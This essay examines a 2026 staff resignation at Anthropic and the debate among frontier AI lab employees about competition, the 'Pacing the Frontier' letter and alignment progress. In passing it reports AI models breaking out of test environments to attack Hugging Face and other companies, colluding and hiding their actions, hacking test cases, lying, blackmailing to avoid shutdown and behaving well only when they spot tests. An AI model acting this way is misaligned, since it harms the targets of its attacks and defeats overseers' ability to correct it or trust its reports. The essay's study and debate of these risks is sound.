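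On the other hand, Coxon's own comparison of the two companies supports what Anthropic's staff believe about OpenAI, though he disagrees with what they conclude from it. Someone who considers only racing or slowing down alone will choose to race, but this omits the option of slowing down together. Coxon addresses this omission by demanding "extraordinary confidence" that no better course exists.

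Individual employees can reason the same way as their companies. Coxon discussed his decision to leave with many colleagues, and told TIME that they broadly agreed about the danger. He described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. One researcher who quits will hardly slow a company down, and may leave it slightly less careful. But if hundreds stay for this reason, the company keeps a workforce it might have lost if they had acted together.

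### How strong the pressure is

Real companies also want to make money. Marks wrote that AI developers keep building because of commercial pressure as well as fear of "less responsible" competitors. The need to attract investors gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason not to fall behind in September 2026, when both were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI reportedly at more than $1 trillion.

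A cautious company might also lose researchers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that top researchers choosing an employer consider its prospects of leading the field and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. Caution could therefore attract some researchers and drive others away.

OpenAI's single week of testing before it launched GPT-4o is probably the clearest case of competition reducing the time for safety work. In a more recent and less clear case, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model, on 28 August 2026, the month after its models attacked Hugging Face. The timing fits Coxon's account, but a company that had fixed its security problems might have started on the same day even without rivals.

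Competition has not made it impossible to slow down, though. Nolan reported that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. These pauses put neither company at much of a disadvantage, since the two had disclosed their incidents about a week apart and neither had to stop while the other carried on unaffected. A long pause by one company while its rivals kept going would better test whether competition prevents companies from slowing down.

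The strongest version of the charge, that no company can prepare properly whatever its intentions, therefore goes beyond the evidence. It also fits poorly with Coxon's own account, in which two companies in the same race treat safety quite differently. Competition seems to shorten the time available and make caution a greater disadvantage, but managers still decide how cautious to be.

### What Coxon wanted instead

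Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, what people were supposed to do about it. This is mostly fair as a criticism of the thread, in which Coxon mentions agreements between labs and a possible ban but asks only lab researchers to do anything.

Coxon was more specific in interviews. He told TIME that the leading companies should at minimum agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. He suggested to WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start, and that wider international agreements might follow.

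In its reply to WIRED, Anthropic said it had consistently acknowledged the dangers of AI. It has also argued that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate on building and releasing more powerful models. The company and Coxon therefore agree on much of the remedy, but they disagree about what to do until it exists. Anthropic continues to build such models, which Coxon was no longer willing to do.

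An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would leave out Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and every developer in China, so the two companies would face the same problem with those competitors that they now face with each other. They would also have to decide what counts as accelerating recursive self-improvement. A strict rule would disrupt ordinary work, because Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, while a loose rule might restrict very little. Gonzales notes that there is no broad consensus on where such limits should lie.

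### The departures of February 2026

Several researchers had already left AI companies in February, but their reasons had less to do with competition. Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team. In a farewell letter quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

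Competition may well have been one of those pressures, but Sharma did not connect them to a rival or to any particular decision. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. Axios reported that he left partly to write poetry. His letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic felt the company's values were under strain, which matters given its reputation. It does not show what Anthropic did wrong, or whether he would have stayed if the industry had been moving more slowly.

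Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, objected to its advertising plans. She warned that advertisements based on what users had told ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knew how to understand or prevent. She also feared that OpenAI might already be eroding its own principles to keep people using the product. Her complaint is loosely connected to the race through OpenAI's need for revenue, but an agreement to pace AI research would not stop the advertising.

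Hieu Pham, also at OpenAI, came closer to Coxon's later warning. Pham wrote on X that week, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing," but did not announce a resignation. Several people left xAI around the same time, most without giving a safety reason.

### The departures from Google DeepMind

Mills wrote that other researchers, "particularly from Google", had resigned over safety. Most of the best-known people who left Google in 2026 did not give that reason. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper behind the design of modern language models, left for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, said he was going to Anthropic. Neither is reported to have given a safety reason. Semafor's *DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent* reported that Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, blamed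 a "ferociously competitive" job market. The Next Web (2026) pointed to the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, and to the fact that Google's own researchers had to queue for its chips.

In August, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start a company in which Google will invest. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described these changes as part of an upheaval at a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition may have led to the changes, but they were not made in protest against it.

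Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned in protest in July. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, he objected to a Pentagon deal that he said lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, after months of urging stronger restrictions. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, recalled that DeepMind, Hassabis and Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and accused them of staying silent or denying that anything had changed.

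Although his complaint was not about AGI, it has some bearing on whether a company will keep its voluntary safety promises during a race. He wrote, "Pledges of conscience often vaporize on contact with power." He also credited Anthropic with defending its own limits on military use, so by his account some companies can keep an expensive promise under pressure.

Two departures that became public in September were clearly about the dangers of advanced AI. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety and alignment, said that capabilities were advancing faster than alignment research and that humanity might be running out of time (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*). He asked AI companies to slow their race, accept more transparency and coordinate on a pace that society could safely absorb.

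Josh Engels explained his decision to leave DeepMind's AGI safety team about three weeks after his departure. He had enjoyed the work, and he chose to join the AI evaluator METR over offers from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said nobody yet knew how to make AI systems safe enough for recursive self-improvement, and cited recent cases of models colluding, hacking into companies and hiding what they had done. He did not consider the individual incidents especially dangerous. At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether the industry was on track to solve it.

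The two men worried about what the whole industry was trying to build, and Kanchwala's account of them contains no complaint that DeepMind was less careful than its rivals. Chughtai's request is similar to Coxon's, but Chughtai had worked on alignment itself, so he was better placed to compare the progress of safety research with that of capabilities.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She also wrote to colleagues that "racing to deploy agentic AI", meaning systems that act on their own, was a terrible idea in today's society, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Coxon feared that companies would lose control of their systems, whereas Liguori objected to what people would use AI for even if it worked as intended. She no longer believed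 that the technology would do more good than harm.

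## Current employees who agree and ask for a way to slow down

Coxon, Chughtai, Engels and Liguori all signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" before they resigned. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with more than a thousand signatures from people who worked at frontier AI companies. Some signers later backed Coxon's warning under their own names but kept their jobs. They want governments to make it possible for all the companies to slow down together.

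### What the signers asked for

The signers argue that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but in their view there is "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. Society may therefore need to buy time to deal with new dangers, improve security and strengthen oversight. They also say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

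They did not say what the tools would be. One might be a way for outsiders to check how much computing power a company is using to train a model, and another might be a treaty that limits the amount.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say what would justify a slowdown. The main reason to start early, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, is that coordinating a slowdown would take a long time, so governments will be too late if they begin only when they need one.

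It is less clear whether the signers want a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". But Samuel Marks, a signer, wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the letter's intent.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signers and the public comments that seventy of them left. Some were much more worried than others. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely ones. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control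 it was "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for years, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He suspected that outsiders would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while signers could take it to mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz, who reprinted his criticism, agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right choice, because far fewer people would have signed a plainer letter. If so, the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many signers fear extinction.

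### Who signed

Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and Ilya Sutskever had signed.

The signers included some of the most senior people in the industry. Dario Amodei and four of Anthropic's six other co-founders signed. OpenAI's signers included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, also signed.

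Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis were not on the first day's list, and Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. But Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed, wrote that Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

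OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

These endorsements make it hard to compare the letter with *A Right to Warn* and its 13 signatories. *A Right to Warn* made demands of the companies, while the 2026 letter made a request to the government, and Anthropic employees signed it alongside their chief executive. The rise from 13 signatures to 1,134 mostly shows that many more people will sign a milder statement when their employer approves, not that dissent grew 87-fold. Even so, nearly a quarter of the 2026 signers withheld their names, perhaps because some signed before they knew what their employer would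 say.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed both letters. The 2026 list also includes a William Saunders and a Daniel M Ziegler, both at Anthropic, who are presumably the former OpenAI employees who signed in 2024.

More than a thousand signatures is still a small share of the industry's workforce. Andrew Trask, whose estimates Mowshowitz reprinted, used LinkedIn staff numbers to estimate that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The figures are rough, partly because some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind. They also don't show that those who didn't sign disagreed. Mowshowitz thought the signature drive had concentrated on senior people, and many other employees may never have considered signing.

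### What they said in September

Evan Hubinger went much further than the letter when he replied to Coxon's thread in September. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", even though it had no plan yet for superintelligence.

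The 10% is Hubinger's personal judgement, and his post gave no calculation for it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The article lists other well-known estimates, but they don't all measure the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% is for human extinction, while Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is much better evidence than his percentage, because he leads alignment science at Anthropic and would probably know if the company had a plan.

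He was worried about later systems, and was not saying that today's Claude is likely to kill anyone. In November 2025 he had written, as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that most current models were "pretty well aligned". He thought he would probably trust the considered values of one older model, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical human, though it was a close call.

Marks, who was writing in a personal capacity, set out the situation in five points:

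1. AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years.
2. They keep building because of commercial incentives, and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers.
3. They cannot program an AI to behave as they would like, and AIs frequently misbehave severely. Models from more than one developer had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without anyone asking them to.
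4. Existing methods can nudge AIs towards better behaviour, but nothing can robustly align them. "Insofar as there is a plan," it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align current AIs.
5. Many staff desperately want to slow down to work out how to build AI more safely.

The plan in the fourth point is a version of the one Jan Leike had at OpenAI in 2023. Its success depends on whether each generation of AI does the job better than the last. If so, small flaws in today's models might shrink over time. Otherwise, each generation could pass its flaws on to a more capable successor, in which people would find them harder to notice.

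Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as an Anthropic safety researcher, but he had already left. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote on 11 September that he had resigned two weeks earlier and would soon join METR. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thought it was "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. His judgement is harsher than Hubinger's, although a company could be trying its best and still underinvest in safety.

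Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, was much more tentative. "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast," he wrote. He was unsure, but thought people should be able to say what a successful pace would look like. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that he posted this hours before Coxon's thread, so he was not replying to it. He also did not endorse the claim that AI might kill everyone, so it would be a mistake to count him as agreeing with Coxon.

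### Why they stay

Marks gave this reason for working at Anthropic: "I hope my work will reduce the chance of these extinction-level bad outcomes." People who think this way see the company as the place where they can do the most useful safety research. Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team working on how to oversee advanced AI, described oversight as a tractable problem that needs more research and time. That view is a reason both to keep working on oversight and to want a slowdown.

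Some people join a frontier company while supporting restraint. Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character, and his comment on the letter was a link to his essay about restraining AI development for the sake of safety.

Critics find this hard to accept. Respected researchers who admit the danger and stay can make a company look more trustworthy than it is, because customers and politicians may assume that such people would leave if things were bad enough. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from colleagues more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Zeteo put the complaint to several of them by name. It asked whether it wasn't Hubinger's job, as head of alignment science, to lead the work on a plan, and whether Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, would really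 give up his equity once the company's planned share sale had made it worth a fortune.

Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. He said that he and his colleagues were scared and that this was not marketing. His promise is hard to test because nobody is offering him that trade. Giving up his shares would not by itself make AI safer, so keeping them doesn't prove he was insincere.

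Marks's reason for staying only partly answers the critics. His research could make AI safer while his presence makes Anthropic look better, and he did not say how he weighed the two. But neither he nor Hubinger used their standing to reassure anyone. If the objection is that silent safety researchers lend a company credibility, warnings this blunt reduce that credibility somewhat. A company preparing to sell shares would not normally want the head of its alignment research to announce that it had no plan for superintelligence. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder, while others suspected deliberate fear marketing.

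Staff may also have more influence while their employers still need them. A researcher who had recently left a top AI company told CNN, as quoted by Slashdot, that self-improving AI could "substantially reduce staff's bargaining power" because models would be able to replace many of them. This is a good reason for staff to speak up soon and to ask something of their employers. "Pacing the Frontier" made no demands of the companies, and its signers did not threaten to leave. A reader of Mowshowitz's post contrasted this with the 2023 letter in which OpenAI's staff pressed the board to bring Altman back, and argued that the 2023 letter worked because it put pressure on the people in charge of the company.

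At least five signers had resigned by the end of October 2026. David Robinson of OpenAI was the fifth. Liguori left mainly over military contracts, but the other four gave reasons related to the dangers of advanced AI.

### Whether the appeal to government lets companies off

If no company can slow down alone, each can keep building while it waits for a treaty. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, suspected bad faith. He wrote that tech companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. An audit requirement would also apply to a company's rivals in the same state, so fear of losing the race is a weaker excuse for opposing audits than for refusing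 to slow down alone.

Some signers wanted companies to act without waiting for the government. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cited this as one sign of how much the signers differed. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted the industry to put more of its capabilities into safety research. Pachocki expected developers to slow down voluntarily, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September.

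But companies do need the government for some of this. Chan and Geoff Penington of OpenAI both mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models, they might have to defend the agreement in court. A government could also check that both companies were complying. The case for government help with a joint slowdown is therefore strong, but it doesn't explain why a company would put off better security or more safety research, which it can pay for without anyone's permission.

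The US administration has shown little enthusiasm for slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day Coxon resigned. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". A great deal of money is also at stake. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

Bessent's argument works best against a pause by the United States alone, which the signers had not requested. Several of them shared his concern. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the country to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors continued. Alex Zhao, also at OpenAI, thought that American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat. But he came to the opposite conclusion from Bessent's, because he feared that such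 a race would lead governments to take terrible risks.

They disagree most about whether China would accept limits that others could check. Bessent was sure it would not pause, while Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China had indicated a desire to cooperate on safety. Neither could know what China would do if the United States also offered to slow down.

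## The case made by staff who stayed and defend their companies

Most staff who defend their companies do not deny the danger. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that nobody senior at Anthropic or OpenAI said Coxon was wrong when he resigned. The defenders mainly disagree with the critics about what the companies should do, and they have made their best arguments in signed essays and posts.

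Defending a company's conduct is different from defending the decision to work there. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman defended OpenAI's conduct in their May 2024 reply to Jan Leike. Joe Carlsmith defended his decision to join Anthropic, but wrote that he would not feel obliged to defend the company. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI mostly made claims about the technology, whose truth does not depend on their employers.

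The companies' press statements add little. After Coxon's thread, OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, and Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Coxon, who agreed that Anthropic was more responsible than OpenAI but still thought Anthropic was gambling with people's lives.

### Learning from each release

Altman and Brockman answered Leike's thread on 18 May 2024 with a joint post on X. They wrote that OpenAI had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and had since learned from how people used it to improve the model's behaviour and the monitoring for abuse. They argued that nobody had a proven method for reaching AGI, so a company needed quick feedback and careful testing at every step. They expected safety work to get harder, and said it would be fine if that delayed future releases.

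Staff who defend gradual release argue that developers cannot foresee everything millions of users will do with a model. They say that if each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, a company can find most problems while they are still small enough to fix, and the rest of society has time to adapt. On this view, companies become ready for AGI by releasing models, so it is less alarming that none is ready today.

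This is a good defence if each generation's failures teach developers how to prevent them in the next, and if no failure is too large to recover from. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher formerly at Redwood Research, is optimistic on both points. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he argues that alignment is easier than expected because developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doubts that a new model could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly.

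But people learn only from the failures they notice. Saunders had told senators that systems might hide their misbehaviour until after release, and a company would get no early feedback from those systems. Some failures also happen before release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so more caution about releasing them would not have prevented the attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer, thinks problems are particularly likely when systems go from being less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they can then do many more things, including deceiving people. If he is right, the lessons from weaker models could fail during that transition, when companies most need them.

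OpenAI's leaders say the company can hold back. Altman and Brockman offered to delay releases, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, later went further, writing on OpenAI's website that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This would cover training models as well as releasing them, so it deals with the Hugging Face problem better than the 2024 reply did. But the promise depends on OpenAI judging correctly, in the middle of a race, when it needs to hold back. Pachocki strongly expected that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and was concerned that "no one is prepared" for the consequences. He did not claim that OpenAI's approach had made it ready.

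Altman and Brockman also did not answer Leike's most specific complaint, that his team was short of computing power. Learning from released models is a poor substitute for that team's research, which was about systems more capable than any OpenAI had released.

### Progress on alignment

Leike now makes the most detailed case that alignment is going well. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he was more optimistic about the problem than he had ever been.

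Earlier in 2025 Leike had been getting nervous. AI companies were relying much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and one worry was that this would produce models that pursued their own goals and deceived people. Several models seemed to confirm this. He said Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases", meaning that it cheated on programming tasks. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote his colleagues a memo about it, which he now thinks did not age well.

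His main evidence for progress comes from automated auditing. An AI agent tries to get the model under test to misbehave in a given scenario, such as one where the model will soon be shut down unless it harms people. Another model then judges the results. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over roughly the same period, and GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

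Anthropic's remedy for behaviour like the blackmail was fairly simple. The company added some example answers, practice prompts and reward data aimed at that behaviour, and the rate fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Results like these could make a model look better than it is if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. Leike replies that Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. The finished model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, whereas one would expect it to misbehave more if its good behaviour had been an act. He could not say the same for other companies' models.

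It is harder to rule out that the audits miss some failures. When a company trains its models against the failures its audits detect, the scores improve even if other failures remain. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but thinks it is the best there is.

Alignment may also have turned out easier than researchers once feared for a more basic reason. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind has noted that it wasn't clear how anyone would teach human values to a system like the company's AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. Language models begin by learning from vast amounts of human writing, so they have some grasp of human values before developers try to instil any. Krier's point does not defend anything DeepMind has done, but it helps explain why written principles, such as the ones Anthropic gives Claude, can work at all.

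*Transformer* objects that the hardest problem, supervising models whose work people can't judge, has not been addressed. People can still read and judge what today's models produce. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

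Leike agrees, and says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". He also reports little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, where it is difficult to say what a good answer would be. But he stands by the plan he had at OpenAI, in which people only have to align a model about as good at alignment research as they are. They could understand and check its work because this is their own field. If humans could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, so could the model.

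He thinks such a model is in sight. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. Every Claude model since Sonnet 3.7 had passed the brainstorming interview the team gives job applicants. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants, so they valued the tools but still wanted at least three-quarters of their people.

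A commenter on Leike's essay identified what may be this plan's weakest point. Human science corrects its mistakes partly because different groups work independently and make different ones. Copies of one model, or of a few closely related models, would tend to make the same mistakes. People also couldn't simply check the parts that need judgement, because researchers use judgement constantly, for instance in deciding what to plot or which result looks interesting. Leike had suggested asking models to replicate their most important findings many times, which would catch random errors but not errors that every copy makes.

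Leike's best answer is that people will still understand the work. But even if they can understand any given piece, they may not have time to read it all, since automated research is meant to produce far more than people could. His fallback, which is less ambitious and more convincing, is that even if models never develop good research taste, automating the engineering would let human researchers get much more done.

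Barak is more doubtful than Leike about handing the work over to AI. In his Windows on Theory essay of March 2026, he agreed that more capable models had also become better aligned, but thought the improvement was too slow for the rising stakes. Models were still sometimes dishonest, still found ways to earn rewards without doing what people wanted, and could still be tricked. He rejected the idea that current alignment was good enough for AI to "take it from here". He thinks the field needs many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, and that companies cannot wait for AI to solve the problem because they will be using it for increasingly risky work in the meantime.

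He would be less hopeful about using models to monitor each other if they began to scheme. Developers would then struggle even to measure how aligned the models were, because models already know so much about their own situation.

Even the most hopeful estimates leave a lot of risk. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Greenblatt thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with international coordination and large investments in safety, and says the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Leike wrote that a problem can be solvable without having been solved yet. So someone could accept everything Leike says about the technology and still think the companies are going too fast.

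Leike added that it is also easy to push a model's behaviour in a bad direction. He thought it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart as the real one. Anthropic's success in easily fixing its models is therefore only partly reassuring, because anyone who controlled the training could undo the work.

### Why join a company one considers dangerous

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith explained why he was joining a company that he thought might help cause human extinction. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

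He joined because he believed that a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't, or can't do as well. It can study the most capable models and share the results, show the public frightening behaviour by models, set good standards for the industry and support regulation with authority. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he was less sure than he would have liked that the company did more good than harm.

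Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He thought that a careful lab with a lead of several months could use that time for automated alignment research and for demonstrating the risks. He was already married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he had a family interest in the company's success.

There is some evidence for this view. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and other companies followed. It also supported California's SB 53, even though the law's rules cost it money. But some critics think OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. If so, Anthropic also helped speed up the race, and the good it does has to outweigh that.

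Carlsmith took several of the complaints against Anthropic seriously. The company now plainly pushes the frontier of AI capabilities, though some early investors seem to have believed it had committed not to. He thought breaking such a commitment would be bad, but that Anthropic's early reluctance to push the frontier was probably genuine, since it had given something up by holding back. He also thought it was bad that Anthropic, like OpenAI, once had secret non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

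Carlsmith's case for working at Anthropic does not depend entirely on the company's record. Someone can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, and he thought several safety researchers he knew were doing so at companies he considered worse. This makes his argument harder to refute, but it also makes his decision to join fairly weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves. He wrote the essay partly to keep people from reading that decision as an endorsement.

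One reader said the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Among other things, the reader thought Carlsmith could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith does support limits on AI development. In a later essay, written at Anthropic but on his own behalf, he treated restraint as one of three things needed to develop advanced AI safely. But he thinks restraint is useful mostly because it gives researchers time to work out how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that research. He also argues that an AI company can promote restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

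That answer works only if the company uses its position well even when doing so is expensive. Carlsmith was wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic accepting crippling commercial losses. He thought there might come a time when it should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would. Another reader asked him what conditions would justify dropping out. Outsiders would need to know those conditions to tell whether that time had come.

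Carlsmith also negotiated some independence before he started. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish about his work there, but can otherwise write what he likes about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He said he would treat any failure of this arrangement as a strong reason to leave. He expected to hold Anthropic equity, and planned to live in a way that would let him comfortably leave the company or see the equity lose value. A reader asked why someone who helps design Claude's character should take equity at all, since he might one day have to say that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith had already acknowledged a continuing risk that the money would distort his judgement.

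### Agreeing with Coxon about the danger

Amodei gave Coxon the most prominent reply. On 13 September 2026, five days after the resignation, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as paddo reported. That same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI. With that remark, he came fairly close to conceding Coxon's point that executives sound calmer in public than in private.

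Amodei (2026) had set out his position the day before in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which described Anthropic's strategy as a middle way. He thought that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he felt the harm of delay personally. Anthropic hoped that showing a careful company could also succeed commercially would make its rivals compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

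Amodei then admitted that this was no longer enough. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and he had become convinced that companies needed to slow the growth of capabilities as well as invest in preventing harm. He and Coxon now agreed on much of the problem, though before September a critic could have said that Amodei underestimated it. They disagreed about how much to slow down and who should decide.

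Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Because many companies can build powerful AI, he thinks how they build it matters enormously, and he does not see the choice as simply whether to build.

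Real differences between companies would support him, and Coxon's own comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI suggests some exist. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The criticism is fair, because care can lower a risk without making it acceptable. According to The Decoder, Amodei has also dismissed the claim that AI provably cannot be made safe as "gobbledegook". He may be right that no such proof exists, but that doesn't show that anyone can make AI safe in the time available.

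Barak called society's lack of preparation perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he did not think a pause was feasible and doubted that governments would use the time wisely. His doubt about governments is a weaker objection than it seems, because alignment researchers could use the extra time even if governments wasted it.

Others distrusted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that his concern was genuine, but asked whether the AI industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that talk of slowing the frontier works as a "moat" that protects a leading company from competitors.

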